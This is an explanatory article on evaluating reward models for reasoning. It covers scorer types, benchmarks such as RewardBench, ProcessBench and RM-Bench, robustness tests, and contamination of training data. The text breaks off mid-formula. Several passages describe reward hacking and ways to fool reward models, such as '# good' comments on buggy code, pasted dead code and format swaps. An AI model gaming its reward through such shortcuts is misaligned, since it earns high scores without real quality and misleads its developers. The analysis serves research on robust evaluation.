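# How reward models for reasoning are evaluated, why the results are fragile, and what would make them more reliable

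## What is a reward model for reasoning, and how is one tested today?

A reward model is a program, usually an adapted language model, that takes a question and an answer and scores the answer's quality. Reward models for reasoning score answers that reach their conclusion in several steps, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, a piece of code, or the run of an agent (a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine). Researchers call the language model that produces these answers the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its own attempts.

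The score can be used to select answers or to train the policy. In selection, the policy writes several answers to the same question and the user receives the one with the highest score, but the policy doesn't change. In training, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including faults. A scoring mistake during training can therefore affect every later answer, while in selection it affects only one.

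It therefore matters a great deal whether the score tracks real quality. Researchers mostly judge this using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for marking them. The meaning of a benchmark result depends on the kind of scorer and the kind of test.

### Four kinds of scorer

Take a small problem. A farmer fills 4 boxes with 6 eggs each, drops 5 eggs and sells the rest for 2 dollars apiece. How much does she earn? A policy answers in three steps:

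1. 4 × 6 = 24, so she has 24 eggs.
2. 24 − 5 = 18, so 18 eggs remain.
3. 18 × 2 = 36, so she earns 36 dollars.

Step 2 is wrong, since 19 eggs remain, and the right answer is 38 dollars.

An outcome reward model takes the question and the complete solution and returns a single number, for instance 0.2 out of 1. A low number is the right response here, but it gives no hint that the trouble lies in the subtraction. Developers can train such a model on solutions labelled right or wrong, or on pairs in which one answer is better than the other. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, set out the usual recipe for pairs, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that A is the better one is

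e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labelled pairs. Only the difference between the scores matters: scores of 2 and 1 give A a 73% chance, and so do scores of 12 and 11. For this reason researchers usually compare scores for answers to the same question and read little into their absolute size.

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step. A good one might score the three steps of the egg solution 0.98, 0.05 and 0.40. The last score is debatable, because step 3 multiplies correctly but starts from a wrong number. Step labels for training are expensive, and *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) describes different ways developers get them. For PRM800K, a widely used set of mathematics solutions, human annotators marked each step good, neutral or bad. For another set, Math-Shepherd, developers used a language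 model instead of annotators. They cut a solution off after a given step, had the model finish it several times, and used the share of completions that reached the right final answer as the value of that step. For the egg solution, perhaps seven of eight completions would reach 38 dollars when it is cut off after step 1, but only one when it is cut off after step 2, because the model happens to correct the mistake. This share measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a partial solution, which is not quite the same as whether the latest step is correct.

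Choosing between whole solutions with a PRM requires combining the step scores into one number, for example by taking the lowest, the last or the product. With the product, ten steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36, so a long correct solution can lose to a short doubtful one.

A model verifier is a language model that writes out its judgement. For the egg solution, it might recompute each line, state that 24 − 5 is 19, and end with the verdict "incorrect". If the user supplies the reference answer, 38, the verifier only has to decide whether the solution's final answer is equivalent. Model verifiers can overlap with the other kinds of reward model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes reward models that score a step by the probability that the verifier's next word is, for example, "yes", so the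 verifier acts as a PRM.

An answer checker is an ordinary program. Here it extracts the final answer, 36, compares it with the reference, 38, and returns 0. For code, a checker runs the answer against a set of tests. Checkers are fast and use little compute, but they work only where somebody has supplied a reference or tests. They also don't check the steps, so if a second slip in step 3 had produced 38, the checker would have returned 1.

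### Tests on labelled examples

The simplest way to test any of these scorers is to run it on answers whose quality people already know. In the commonest form each item holds a question, a better answer and a worse one. Ranking accuracy is the share of items on which the better answer gets the higher score:

ranking accuracy = (items with score of better answer > score of worse answer) / (all items)

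RewardBench, released by Lambert and colleagues, tests whether a reward model scores a correct solution above a faulty one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Its mathematics part pairs 447 reference solutions with faulty ones from a language model. Its code part has 984 pairs across six programming languages, each with a correct program and a buggy one.

More wrong answers make an item harder. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set one right answer against three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the right one above all three. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. They report that reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, which they attribute to more challenging data. Some of the drop may come simply from requiring three wins instead of one. A model that wins 90% of single comparisons would win all three only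 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent, though they are not fully independent because they share the same right answer. RewardMATH, a 2024 benchmark for mathematics alone, also has more than two answers per item.

Ranking accuracy measures only which response scores higher, not by how much. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scores a true sentence about Schrödinger's cat 4.48 and a false one that differs by a single word 4.47. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 0.01 corresponds to about a 50.25% probability of preferring the true sentence, yet ranking accuracy counts it as fully correct.

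RM-Bench has a more complex design than RewardBench. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues took a right and a wrong answer to each question from the same model, GPT-4o, and produced each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. "Hard" accuracy is the average over comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" accuracy over those in which the styles match, and "easy" accuracy over those in which the right answer has the more elaborate style.

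Training runs for reasoning often need a different skill, because the scorer gets one answer at a time and has to judge whether it agrees with a reference. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill. Each item holds a question, a reference answer, one model answer and a label marking the model answer right or wrong. Accuracy is the share of items on which the scorer's verdict matches the label. A scorer that returns a number first needs a cut-off to turn it into a verdict. Accuracy also depends on the mix of labels. The main set has 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, so giving every answer the same verdict scores 50%. The harder set, drawn from cases where strong models disagreed, has 291 right and 709 wrong answers. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on the harder set, 1.7 points more than a program that rejected every answer would score.

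Once the items are labeled, testing another reward model only requires running it on them. The result shows how well the model distinguishes between preselected answers, but not how well it would do on answers from a new policy. Because the items are usually public, contamination and benchmark overfitting can also inflate the score. Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. Benchmark overfitting is a gain on a particular test that comes from repeatedly tuning or selecting against it and does not carry over to other data.

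### Finding the first wrong step

Testing a PRM requires labels on the steps of a solution. The standard test is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to mathematics problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad level. The task is to identify the earliest step that contains an error, or to report that there is none. For a solution with steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁, the output is the index i of that step, or −1 if every step is correct. For the egg solution, the correct output is 1, which means the second step because the count starts at 0.

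In one item, the problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign. This error is in the third paragraph, so the label is 2, counting from zero. The later steps have no labels, because a step can follow correctly from a false premise, as 18 × 2 = 36 does above, and there is no clear way to mark such a step.

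Such labels take a lot of work to produce. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed on its label. They discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation.

A PRM scores each step, so the tester sets a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it as the predicted error. For PRMs that don't label steps as correct or incorrect, Zheng and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best result on the grade-school part of ProcessBench. This must have given those models a slight advantage on that part.

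The benchmark's main score combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of faulty solutions for which the model names exactly the right step, and b the share of correct solutions for which it reports no error. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose a PRM accepts 90% of the correct solutions but finds the first wrong step in only 45% of the faulty ones. Then F1 = (2 × 45 × 90) / (45 + 90) = 8,100 / 135 = 60, while the ordinary average would be 67.5. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower accuracy, which prevents trivial strategies from scoring well. A model that always reports "no error" has accuracies of 0 and 100, which average to 50 but give an F1 of 0.

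Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, report that a PRM trained on PRM800K accepts 90.1% of the correct solutions on MATH, a set of competition problems, and finds the first error in 48.0% of the faulty ones, which gives an F1 of 62.6. Its average F1 over all four parts of ProcessBench was 56.5, the best for a PRM in the 2024 results. Zhang and colleagues' strongest PRM now reaches 75.8. Both score below o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, which reached 87.9 when Zheng and colleagues simply prompted it to act as a verifier.

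A model can fail on a faulty solution either by placing the first error at the wrong step or by missing it entirely, and F1 treats both failures alike. When Zhang and colleagues analysed step judgements made without seeing the later steps, the first error was located correctly in 49.2% of cases, placed at the wrong step in 37.6%, and missed in only 13.2%. A PRM that flags the error one step late may still work well for someone who only wants to reject bad solutions.

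PRMBench, another step benchmark, has about 6,200 items and 83,000 steps. It groups errors by type under the headings simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, and also reports an F1 for detecting them. Sources disagree on whether humans annotated it. Pan and colleagues list humans as its annotators, while *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) marks it as not human-annotated.

Fan and colleagues built a benchmark for agents, whose steps can be sensible without making progress. Annotators labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory, such as opening a valid web address that is down) or −1 (wrong or harmful). Once a step is wrong, the steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects the error or turns to an independent subtask. By that rule, step 3 of the egg solution would count as wrong.

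Each model gets two scores, the share of all steps it labels correctly and the share of runs in which it puts the first −1 in the right place. The best of 20 language models, Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode, scored 81.6% and 65.8% respectively. The gap makes sense because one early mistake can make many later steps −1, and a model can label those steps correctly by recognising that the run has gone wrong, even if it cannot tell where.

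### Best-of-N selection

In another kind of test, the policy generates N answers to each question and the reward model picks one. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of questions for which the picked answer is correct. Interpreting this number requires two other measures.

Suppose the policy answers the egg question eight times and arrives at 36 dollars four times, at 38 three times and at 40 once. Majority voting takes the most frequent final answer, 36, and is wrong. Picking at random succeeds with a chance of 3 in 8. A reward model succeeds if any of the three correct solutions gets the top score. It has that opportunity only because the eight answers include a correct one, and pass@k measures how often this is so: it is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

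pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 3/8 and k = 8, pass@k is 98%. Pass@k doesn't use a reward model, and it is the upper limit for best-of-N. Majority voting doesn't need a reward model either, so a useful reward model should beat it.

Some scorers do worse than majority voting. Fan and colleagues had five language models choose among eight runs per task on GAIA, a set of research tasks for agents. Majority voting got 49.1%, and at least one of the eight runs was correct on 77.4% of tasks (pass@8). When the models judged only whether a run had succeeded, their picks were right in 35.9% to 56.6% of cases. When they also judged individual steps, the range rose to 43.4% to 64.2%. The best result was still 13 points below pass@8. The number of tasks is small, though. All the percentages fit a set of 53, in which case one task changes a score by almost two points.

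Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, turned this kind of test into a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They stored 32 answers from the same language model to each of 2,555 prompts and used a program to mark each answer right or wrong. They removed most prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never got right, since these leave the reward model little to choose between. A tester draws K of the stored answers to each prompt, has the reward model pick one, and plots the accuracy of its picks for K from 1 to 32. A larger K makes the set more likely to contain a right answer, but also a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. Accuracy can therefore fall as K grows, so Frick and colleagues record the peak as well as the accuracy at K = 32. A separate part of PPE holds 16,038 pairs of answers with votes from users of Chatbot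 Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models.

Best-of-N requires generating and scoring many answers per question, but not training a policy. If the answers are already stored, they only need to be scored. The method directly tests whether the reward model is good at selecting answers. Zheng and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on the model that generated the answers, and that it doesn't show in detail how well a PRM judges steps.

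### Training a policy and measuring it

The most direct way to test a reward model meant for training is to train a policy with it and evaluate the policy. Frick and colleagues consider this the ultimate test but too expensive for routine use, because each reward model needs its own training run and evaluation. They ran this test for a selection of reward models, put the trained policies on Chatbot Arena, and used the users' votes to find out which cheaper measurements agree with the results.

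Training tests are expensive, and their results are hard to interpret because the final quality of a policy also depends on the learning algorithm, the training data and how answers are sampled. Pan and colleagues warn that an improvement may come from some peculiarity of the training pipeline and be only weak evidence about the reward. A training test gives the most relevant result, but that result is specific to one combination of policy, data and algorithm.

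In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) tested one PRM in all three ways. They trained it without correctness labels, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to the marks "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. On ProcessBench, it beat a baseline that used the same language model as a judge by up to 15 percentage points. When selecting among 256 answers from a small Llama model, it beat majority voting by up to 6.9 points, and in best-of-8 selection it was about level with PRMs trained on human labels. As a training reward, it did better than a PRM trained with correctness labels on the same data, which quickly led to reward hacking, where the policy scores highly without reasoning better. One policy trained with the unsupervised PRM ended up 4% more accurate than when trained with an answer checker. Label-trained PRMs therefore roughly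 matched the unsupervised one at selection, but the one in the training comparison was clearly worse, a contrast that a single kind of test would have missed.

### The main benchmarks

Nearly all the benchmarks in common use belong to the labelled kind. PPE is the main exception, with its built-in best-of-K test.

| Benchmark | What one item contains | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | A prompt with a better and a worse answer | Ranking accuracy; 50% by chance |
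| RM-Bench (2024) | A right and a wrong answer, each in three styles | Ranking accuracy over nine pairings: easy, normal, hard |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | One right and three wrong answers; a small subset has several right ones | Share of items with the right answer on top, 25% by chance; a separate score for the subset |
| PPE (2024) | Two answers with a human vote, or 32 answers marked right or wrong | Ranking accuracy; agreement with the human ranking of models; best-of-K curve |
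| RewardMATH (2024) | A mathematics problem with more than two candidate solutions | Ranking accuracy |
| ProcessBench (2024) | A mathematics solution, with the first wrong step marked if there is one | F1 of the accuracies on faulty and correct solutions |
| PRMBench (2025) | A mathematics solution with labelled types of step error | F1 for detecting errors |
| VerifyBench (2025) | A question, a reference, one answer and a right-or-wrong label | Share of verdicts that match the label |
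| AgentProcessBench (2026) | An agent's run with each step labelled +1, 0 or −1 | Step accuracy; first-error accuracy |

### What a good benchmark should have

Pan and colleagues name five properties that a benchmark for reward models should have, including coverage and bias control. Coverage means many types of task, a range of difficulty, and several candidate answers per question, with wrong answers of different kinds and preferably from different language models. Bias control means that the format and marking should not favour some scorers for irrelevant reasons. Their examples of sources of bias include multiplying step scores together and the tendency of model verifiers to give higher scores to their own answers.

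These two demands can conflict. If the right answer comes from one model and the wrong answer from another, a reward model may pick the right one by its style. Liu and colleagues avoided this in mathematics and code by taking both answers from GPT-4o, but they lost variety. PPE comes closer to meeting both demands because it draws on four models but compares each answer only with others from the same model.

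Sensitivity means that a small change in wording that makes an answer wrong should clearly change the score. The scores for the Schrödinger pair differ by only 0.01, which fails this requirement even though the ranking is right. Scalability means that labelling and scoring should run automatically on large sets. This works well for final answers and code, which a program can check, but is harder for step labels like those in ProcessBench, where even mathematicians with doctoral-level training often needed a fourth or fifth opinion.

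The last property is correlation with the policy, meaning that reward models that do better on the benchmark should also yield better policies. Pan and colleagues note that reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies of very different quality, so this correlation cannot be assumed. Checking it requires training runs, whereas the other four properties can be checked from the items and scores alone.

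## Can a reward model score well without judging correctness?

A reward model can score well without judging correctness if something else distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones. For example, in every item in the mathematics part of RewardBench, the right solution uses a common typesetting command to put its final answer in a box, while the wrong solution gives its answer under the heading "# Answer". A program that checked only for the box would score 100%.

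*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models use this formatting clue. One item asks for angle B in a triangle ABC inscribed in a circle, where AB is the diameter and angle A is 14°. The right solution subtracts 14° and the right angle at C from 180° and puts the answer, 76°, in a box. The wrong one places the right angle at B and writes 90 under a heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two answer formats, left the rest of each solution unchanged, and ran ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Accuracy fell for nine of the ten. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 dropped from 95% to 73%, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same developer from 91% to 71%. The exception, InternLM2-20B-reward, stayed at about 95%.

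The box can't fully explain the original scores, because a model that relied on it alone would have scored close to zero after the swap. But the remaining accuracy doesn't prove that the models were checking the mathematics. The right solutions in these items are human-written references and the wrong ones come from a language model, so they differ in more than the format of the answer. People skip steps, for example, and *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) relays the concern that the right solutions consistently have fewer steps than the wrong ones. A reward model that favors solutions with fewer steps would still do well after the swap.

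*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the box as one reason for calling RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models. The other reason is that top scores already exceed 95%, which leaves little to measure. Researchers still use it, though. For example, *RightDiff* (November 2026) reports results on both RewardBench and RM-Bench.

### One right solution against nine wrong ones

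Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) raised the problem of mismatched solutions earlier, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. They object to comparing a human-written solution with a machine-written one, and to relying on a single wrong solution, which may be easy to reject. Their benchmark, RewardMATH, has 483 problems, each with one right and nine wrong solutions. GPT-4 rewrote the right solutions so that all ten read like the work of a language model. A reward model gets credit for a problem only if it scores the right solution above all nine others, which random guessing achieves 10% of the time. They also report a more lenient measure, the average of 1 divided by the right solution's rank, so that second place earns half a point.

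*AceMath* (2024) reports that accuracy on RewardBench mathematics had passed 95%, while most reward models scored only around 30% or less on RewardMATH. Part of the gap arises because RewardMATH, like RewardBench 2, requires the correct solution to score higher than several wrong ones instead of one. If the comparisons were independent, a model that got 95% of them right would rank the correct solution above all nine wrong ones on only 63% of problems. But a score of 30% corresponds to getting about 87% of single comparisons right, or fewer if the successes cluster on the same problems, so the matched solutions were also harder to judge.

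The change in ranking is harder to explain by the marking rule. Kim and colleagues found that Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, one of the best models in their RewardBench comparison, scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench. Apart from the GPT-4 family, general language models used as judges mostly scored near zero. When they rated solutions one at a time, they often gave right and wrong solutions the same mark, and a tie counts as a failure.

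### Changes that should move the score and changes that should not

RewardMATH removes known clues from the items. A more general approach is to edit an answer and watch the score. Take a question x and a correct solution y. Let y′ be a version that says the same thing in different words or formatting, and y″ a version with a broken step. A sound scorer r should satisfy two conditions:

- invariance: r(x, y′) ≈ r(x, y)
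- sensitivity: r(x, y″) is clearly lower than r(x, y)

The egg problem from the previous section shows why testing only invariance or only sensitivity is not enough. The correct solution has 24 − 5 = 19 and ends with 38 dollars. A scorer that returns 0.9 for every solution passes any test of invariance, because rewording a solution never changes its score, but it also gives 0.9 to the solution with 24 − 5 = 18. Another scorer, which compares the text word for word with a stored model solution, would pass a test of sensitivity because it marks down the version with 18. However, it also marks down "19 eggs are left" because the stored text has "19 eggs remain".

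Real process reward models (PRMs) have the first of these faults. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that leading PRMs barely change their scores when a correct solution is reworded, but often miss reasoning that the testers have deliberately corrupted. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) gives an example in which a step introduces the constraint 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number satisfies, yet the PRM scored the step 0.973. A proper test of sensitivity would also score the repaired step, −5 ≤ x ≤ 5, but a score of 0.973 leaves almost no room for the repaired step to score higher.

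*EST-PRM* (2026) describes two ways to measure a failure of invariance. The tester changes a solution while keeping its final answer and correctness label the same, so correctness cannot justify any change in the score. One measure is how much the scores rise, and the other is how much the correlation between score and correctness weakens. Scores can rise without the correlation weakening. For example, if a change in wording added 0.1 to the score of every solution, right or wrong, the correlation would stay the same, and best-of-N selection among solutions that all had the new wording would pick the same answers. However, a policy in training could gain 0.1 just by adopting that wording.

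### Style against content

RM-Bench tests both conditions together, since each comparison pairs a right answer with a wrong one and many of the pairs also differ in style. Liu and colleagues started with GPT-4o's usual detailed, formatted answers, then had the same model remove the formatting and summarise the plain text. In mathematics and code, right and wrong answers in the same style are almost equal in length, so length barely helps identify the right one. The summarised mathematics answers average 319 tokens (the word pieces that language models read) when right and 321 when wrong, and the formatted ones average 720 in both cases. In chat and safety, the formatted wrong answers are longer than the right ones, averaging 489 tokens against 423 in chat and 438 against 385 in safety, so preferring the shorter answer would help a reward model there.

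The early results were poor. Liu and colleagues report that the best of nearly 40 reward models in 2024 was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier version of the model that scored 95% on RewardBench mathematics before the format swap. On RM-Bench's hard mathematics comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, it gave the right answer the higher score only 28.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

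Reward models have since improved considerably. Wang and colleagues trained new ones on more than 40,000 pairs of answers with human preference labels, covering general questions, science, code and several languages. The table compares their accuracy across all four of RM-Bench's subjects (chat, safety, mathematics and code) with that of the 2024 leader.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
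| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, code data only | 94.0% | 82.1% | 52.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, English data | 92.1% | 85.7% | 71.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, multilingual data | 86.5% | 85.4% | 80.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, written critiques, average of 32 | 92.1% | 88.5% | 75.9% |

The English and multilingual models score almost the same when the two answers match in style, so the nine-point gap between them on hard comparisons comes from how they respond to style. Wang and colleagues attribute most of this effect to length. When both answers are short, the English model scores the right one higher 84.6% of the time, but this drops to 59.8% when the wrong answer is replaced with its long version. The multilingual model drops only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

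The model trained only on code data has the highest easy score in the table and one of the lowest hard scores. Its annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, which is reasonable for software that other people must maintain. But RM-Bench's code problems test whether a model prefers a right answer to a wrong one, and the learned preference for well-presented code lowers its hard score. Even careful labelling can teach a model a shortcut if the labels also measure other qualities people want.

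The last row is a generative reward model, which writes a critique before it gives a score. Averaged over 32 critiques, it scored 93.2% in mathematics and 79.0% in code. In 2024, none of the top 20 reward models scored above 71.4% in mathematics or 59.4% in code. A single critique takes over 100 times the compute of an ordinary score, so 32 take over 3,200 times as much. Writing a critique seems to help the model find errors, but style still affects its scores. Its easy and hard scores differ by 16 points, compared with 6.5 for the multilingual model.

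### Rewriting an existing benchmark

Wu and colleagues' format swap is one of 28 changes they made to RewardBench items. Some changes follow a fixed template, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate natural variation through paraphrases or typing errors, and a third group targets mathematics, code or safety. Wu and colleagues focus more on whether the ranking of the two answers stays the same than on the raw scores, because wrapping both answers in quotation marks might justifiably lower both scores but shouldn't change which answer is better.

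The largest effects in code came from comments, which don't affect how a program runs. Wu and colleagues added "# bad" after every line of the correct Python program and "# good" after every line of the buggy one. All ten reward models lost at least 35 points. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, fell from 96% to 10%, and a 70-billion-parameter model that compares answers in words fell from 99% to 42%. When both programs got "# bad", eight of the ten changed by 7 points or less. Odd comments alone therefore had little effect on most of the models, which suggests that they were relying on the difference between the comments to judge the code.

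In another test, Wu and colleagues pasted the buggy program after the correct one and vice versa. The pasted code never runs because it comes after the return statement. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2's accuracy fell from 93% to 15%.

Pan and colleagues offer a reason for such swings. They point out that even a small edit turns an answer into a different sequence of tokens, which probably wasn't in the reward model's training data, so the model has to extrapolate to score it.

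The changes also altered the models' ranking. The most accurate of the seven models that output a plain score lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Several of the seven started within a point or two of each other, which makes the reordering less serious, but small differences at the top of RewardBench are still a poor basis for choosing a reward model.

Wu and colleagues then tried to train the weakness away. For each answer y with a human rating s, they generated a paraphrase y′ and minimised

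(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where α, set to 10, controls how heavily a difference between the two scores counts. The second term demands invariance, and on its own it would be satisfied by a scorer that returns the same number for everything. The first term prevents this by tying the scores to the ratings. On the mathematics and code items, the average loss of accuracy under the changes shrank from 20.7 points to 15.8, while accuracy on the untouched items slipped from 86.6% to 84.9%. The training data were chat conversations, so it is encouraging that the benefit reached mathematics and code at all. But about three quarters of the loss remained.

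### Taking the question away

A solution is correct only as an answer to a particular question, so in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) changed the questions while keeping the solutions the same. They removed the question, replaced it with one from another problem, or replaced its numbers with random ones. In separate runs, they kept the question and cut steps from the solution. They tested four reward models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems, and measured how the changes affected the scores and best-of-N accuracy.

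| Policy and reward model | No selection | Normal question | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork PRM 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork PRM 7B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, outcome reward model 8B, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, PRM 8B, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

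Between 71% and 93% of the gain from selection remained when the question was removed. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on coherence and give little weight to whether they solve the problem.

This striking result supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title, because many errors are visible without the question. Anyone can see that 24 − 5 is not 18 without knowing about the farmer, and a solution normally repeats the numbers it needs. A perfect judge of mathematics would therefore keep much of its ability to rank solutions without the question. It would miss errors that come from misreading the question, such as adding the dropped eggs instead of subtracting them. A set of solutions containing only errors of this kind would be a much better test.

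These reward models evidently do use the question, however, when there is one. In the runs with a question from another problem, practically every solution is wrong, so a sound scorer has no basis for choosing among them. Accuracy should fall to about the level of no selection, and in three of the four rows it did. Random numbers in the question also changed the scores substantially, especially on grade-school problems, as they should, because the old solution no longer fits. But the experiment shows that the reward models can get most of their benchmark gain without the question, so a good best-of-N result is weak evidence that a reward model checks the solution against the problem.

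### How far to trust these tests

A test of invariance is valid only if the rewrite keeps the meaning. Swapping two answer formats by rule is safe, or nearly so. Paraphrasing by a language model is less safe, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond small manual checks, they have no strict guarantee that the meaning is kept. For some automatic rewrites, such as repeated translation into Spanish and back, they required a minimum similarity to the original. That would offer little protection in mathematics, where changing 19 to 18 barely alters the text but makes it wrong. Their benchmark lists paraphrases and typing errors only for items outside mathematics and code, so its evidence on reasoning comes mainly from the safer, rule-based changes. RM-Bench has a similar weakness, because GPT-4o wrote the shortened versions and a summary can drop the step that contained the error.

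The problem grows when the rewriting is aimed at a particular reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts from pairs that a model ranks correctly and uses the model's gradients, which show how much each word influences the score, to decide which words to change. The search runs for up to 15 rounds and stops once the ranking flips. It can find weaknesses that no fixed list contains. But it also accepts any rewrite that flips the ranking by changing the meaning, so somebody has to check these flips by hand before counting them as the model's failures.

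Benchmark developers can use rewrites to check their own items too. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of answers tailored to individual users, used a language model to reword every answer and reports that the reward models' preferences held. A check like this would expose a phrase that gives away the preferred answer, but not a clue that survives rewording, such as the number of steps.

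Doing well on one set of changes is also weak evidence that a reward model will do well on another. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a sound answer and one altered to exploit a known weakness. On average the models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but every model did no better than mediocre on at least one type of change. One model scored the sound answer higher in only 21.4% of pairs on "hedge stripping", the removal of expressions of uncertainty. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse on most types than models with 3 and 8 billion, so greater size did not ensure better results. Developers have also begun to use the older tests to compare training methods. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for instance, reports reWordBench results for reward models trained to be robust. Once developers choose between methods by their reWordBench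 scores, a high score is weaker evidence of robustness to changes the benchmark doesn't include.

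## Have reward models been trained on their own tests?

Some reward models have been trained on at least part of their tests. In autumn 2024, developers whose reward model had led the RewardBench ranking learned that their training data shared text with hundreds of the benchmark's questions. They found the same problem in two other popular training sets. It is harder to establish whether the overlap raised any model's score, because a question alone reveals much less than a question with its answers and labels.

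### How test material reaches a reward model

Suppose the egg problem is a test item, and the reward model has to score the solution ending in 38 dollars above the one ending in 36. The reward model's preference data (pairs of answers with a label for the better one) may include the same problem with solutions written by other language models. Even if the reward model was never trained on the test solutions, it can learn that solutions ending in 38 get the better label, and rank the test pair by its last number without checking the subtraction. Shared prompts can therefore inflate scores in mathematics, where all the right solutions to a problem end in the same answer. They help the reward model much less when the prompt asks for a poem, because there is no single right answer to learn.

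If the training data also contain the test's answers and labels, the reward model can learn the test's rankings. It could then score 100% on the test without being any better on other problems. This is a risk with PRMBench because its developers built it from PRM800K, which many PRMs are trained on. Pisano and Navigli therefore leave every PRM trained on PRM800K out of their PRMBench comparison. PRM800K and ProcessBench also both include problems from the MATH test set, so they removed those problems from the training data for their own PRMs. They could apply these rules only where they knew the training data, and their PRMBench comparison includes one PRM whose developers disclosed no training details and another trained on a non-public dataset.

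The same risk exists outside mathematics. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model's internal representation of an answer contains information about qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Its answers and ratings come from HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF, two public datasets that developers can also use for training.

Test problems can also enter through pretraining, when the underlying language model learns from huge amounts of text. If that text included the egg problem and its answer, a reward model built on the language model may favour 38 before it has seen any preference data. This would inflate its accuracy on old, widely copied problems but not on new ones. Cleaning the preference data doesn't fix this, and outsiders can rarely check for it because few developers publish their pretraining data. The policy can also have seen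 test problems in pretraining, which inflates the results of training tests.

### RewardBench questions in the Skywork data

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) collected about 82,000 preference pairs from public sources and trained two reward models on them. The larger one, with 27 billion parameters, ranked first on RewardBench with 93.8%. About a third of the pairs came from a dataset called Magpie Ultra, for which the language model Llama 3.1 405B wrote both the questions and the answers. The Magpie method gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues with a plausible user question. Because the questions are not copied from existing sources, they should not include benchmark questions. However, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, a public note by RewardBench project leader Nathan Lambert, reported an overlap between the Magpie data and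 the benchmark. Lambert wrote that he "would never expect a Magpie dataset to be contaminated".

The script published with the note splits each prompt into all its runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words and counts the runs that a RewardBench prompt shares with a Skywork prompt. A single shared run of seven words is enough for a match. A longer match contains many such runs, so an unbroken match of L words (13 or more) gets a score of

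(L − 6) + (L − 7) + … + (L − 12) = 7L − 63

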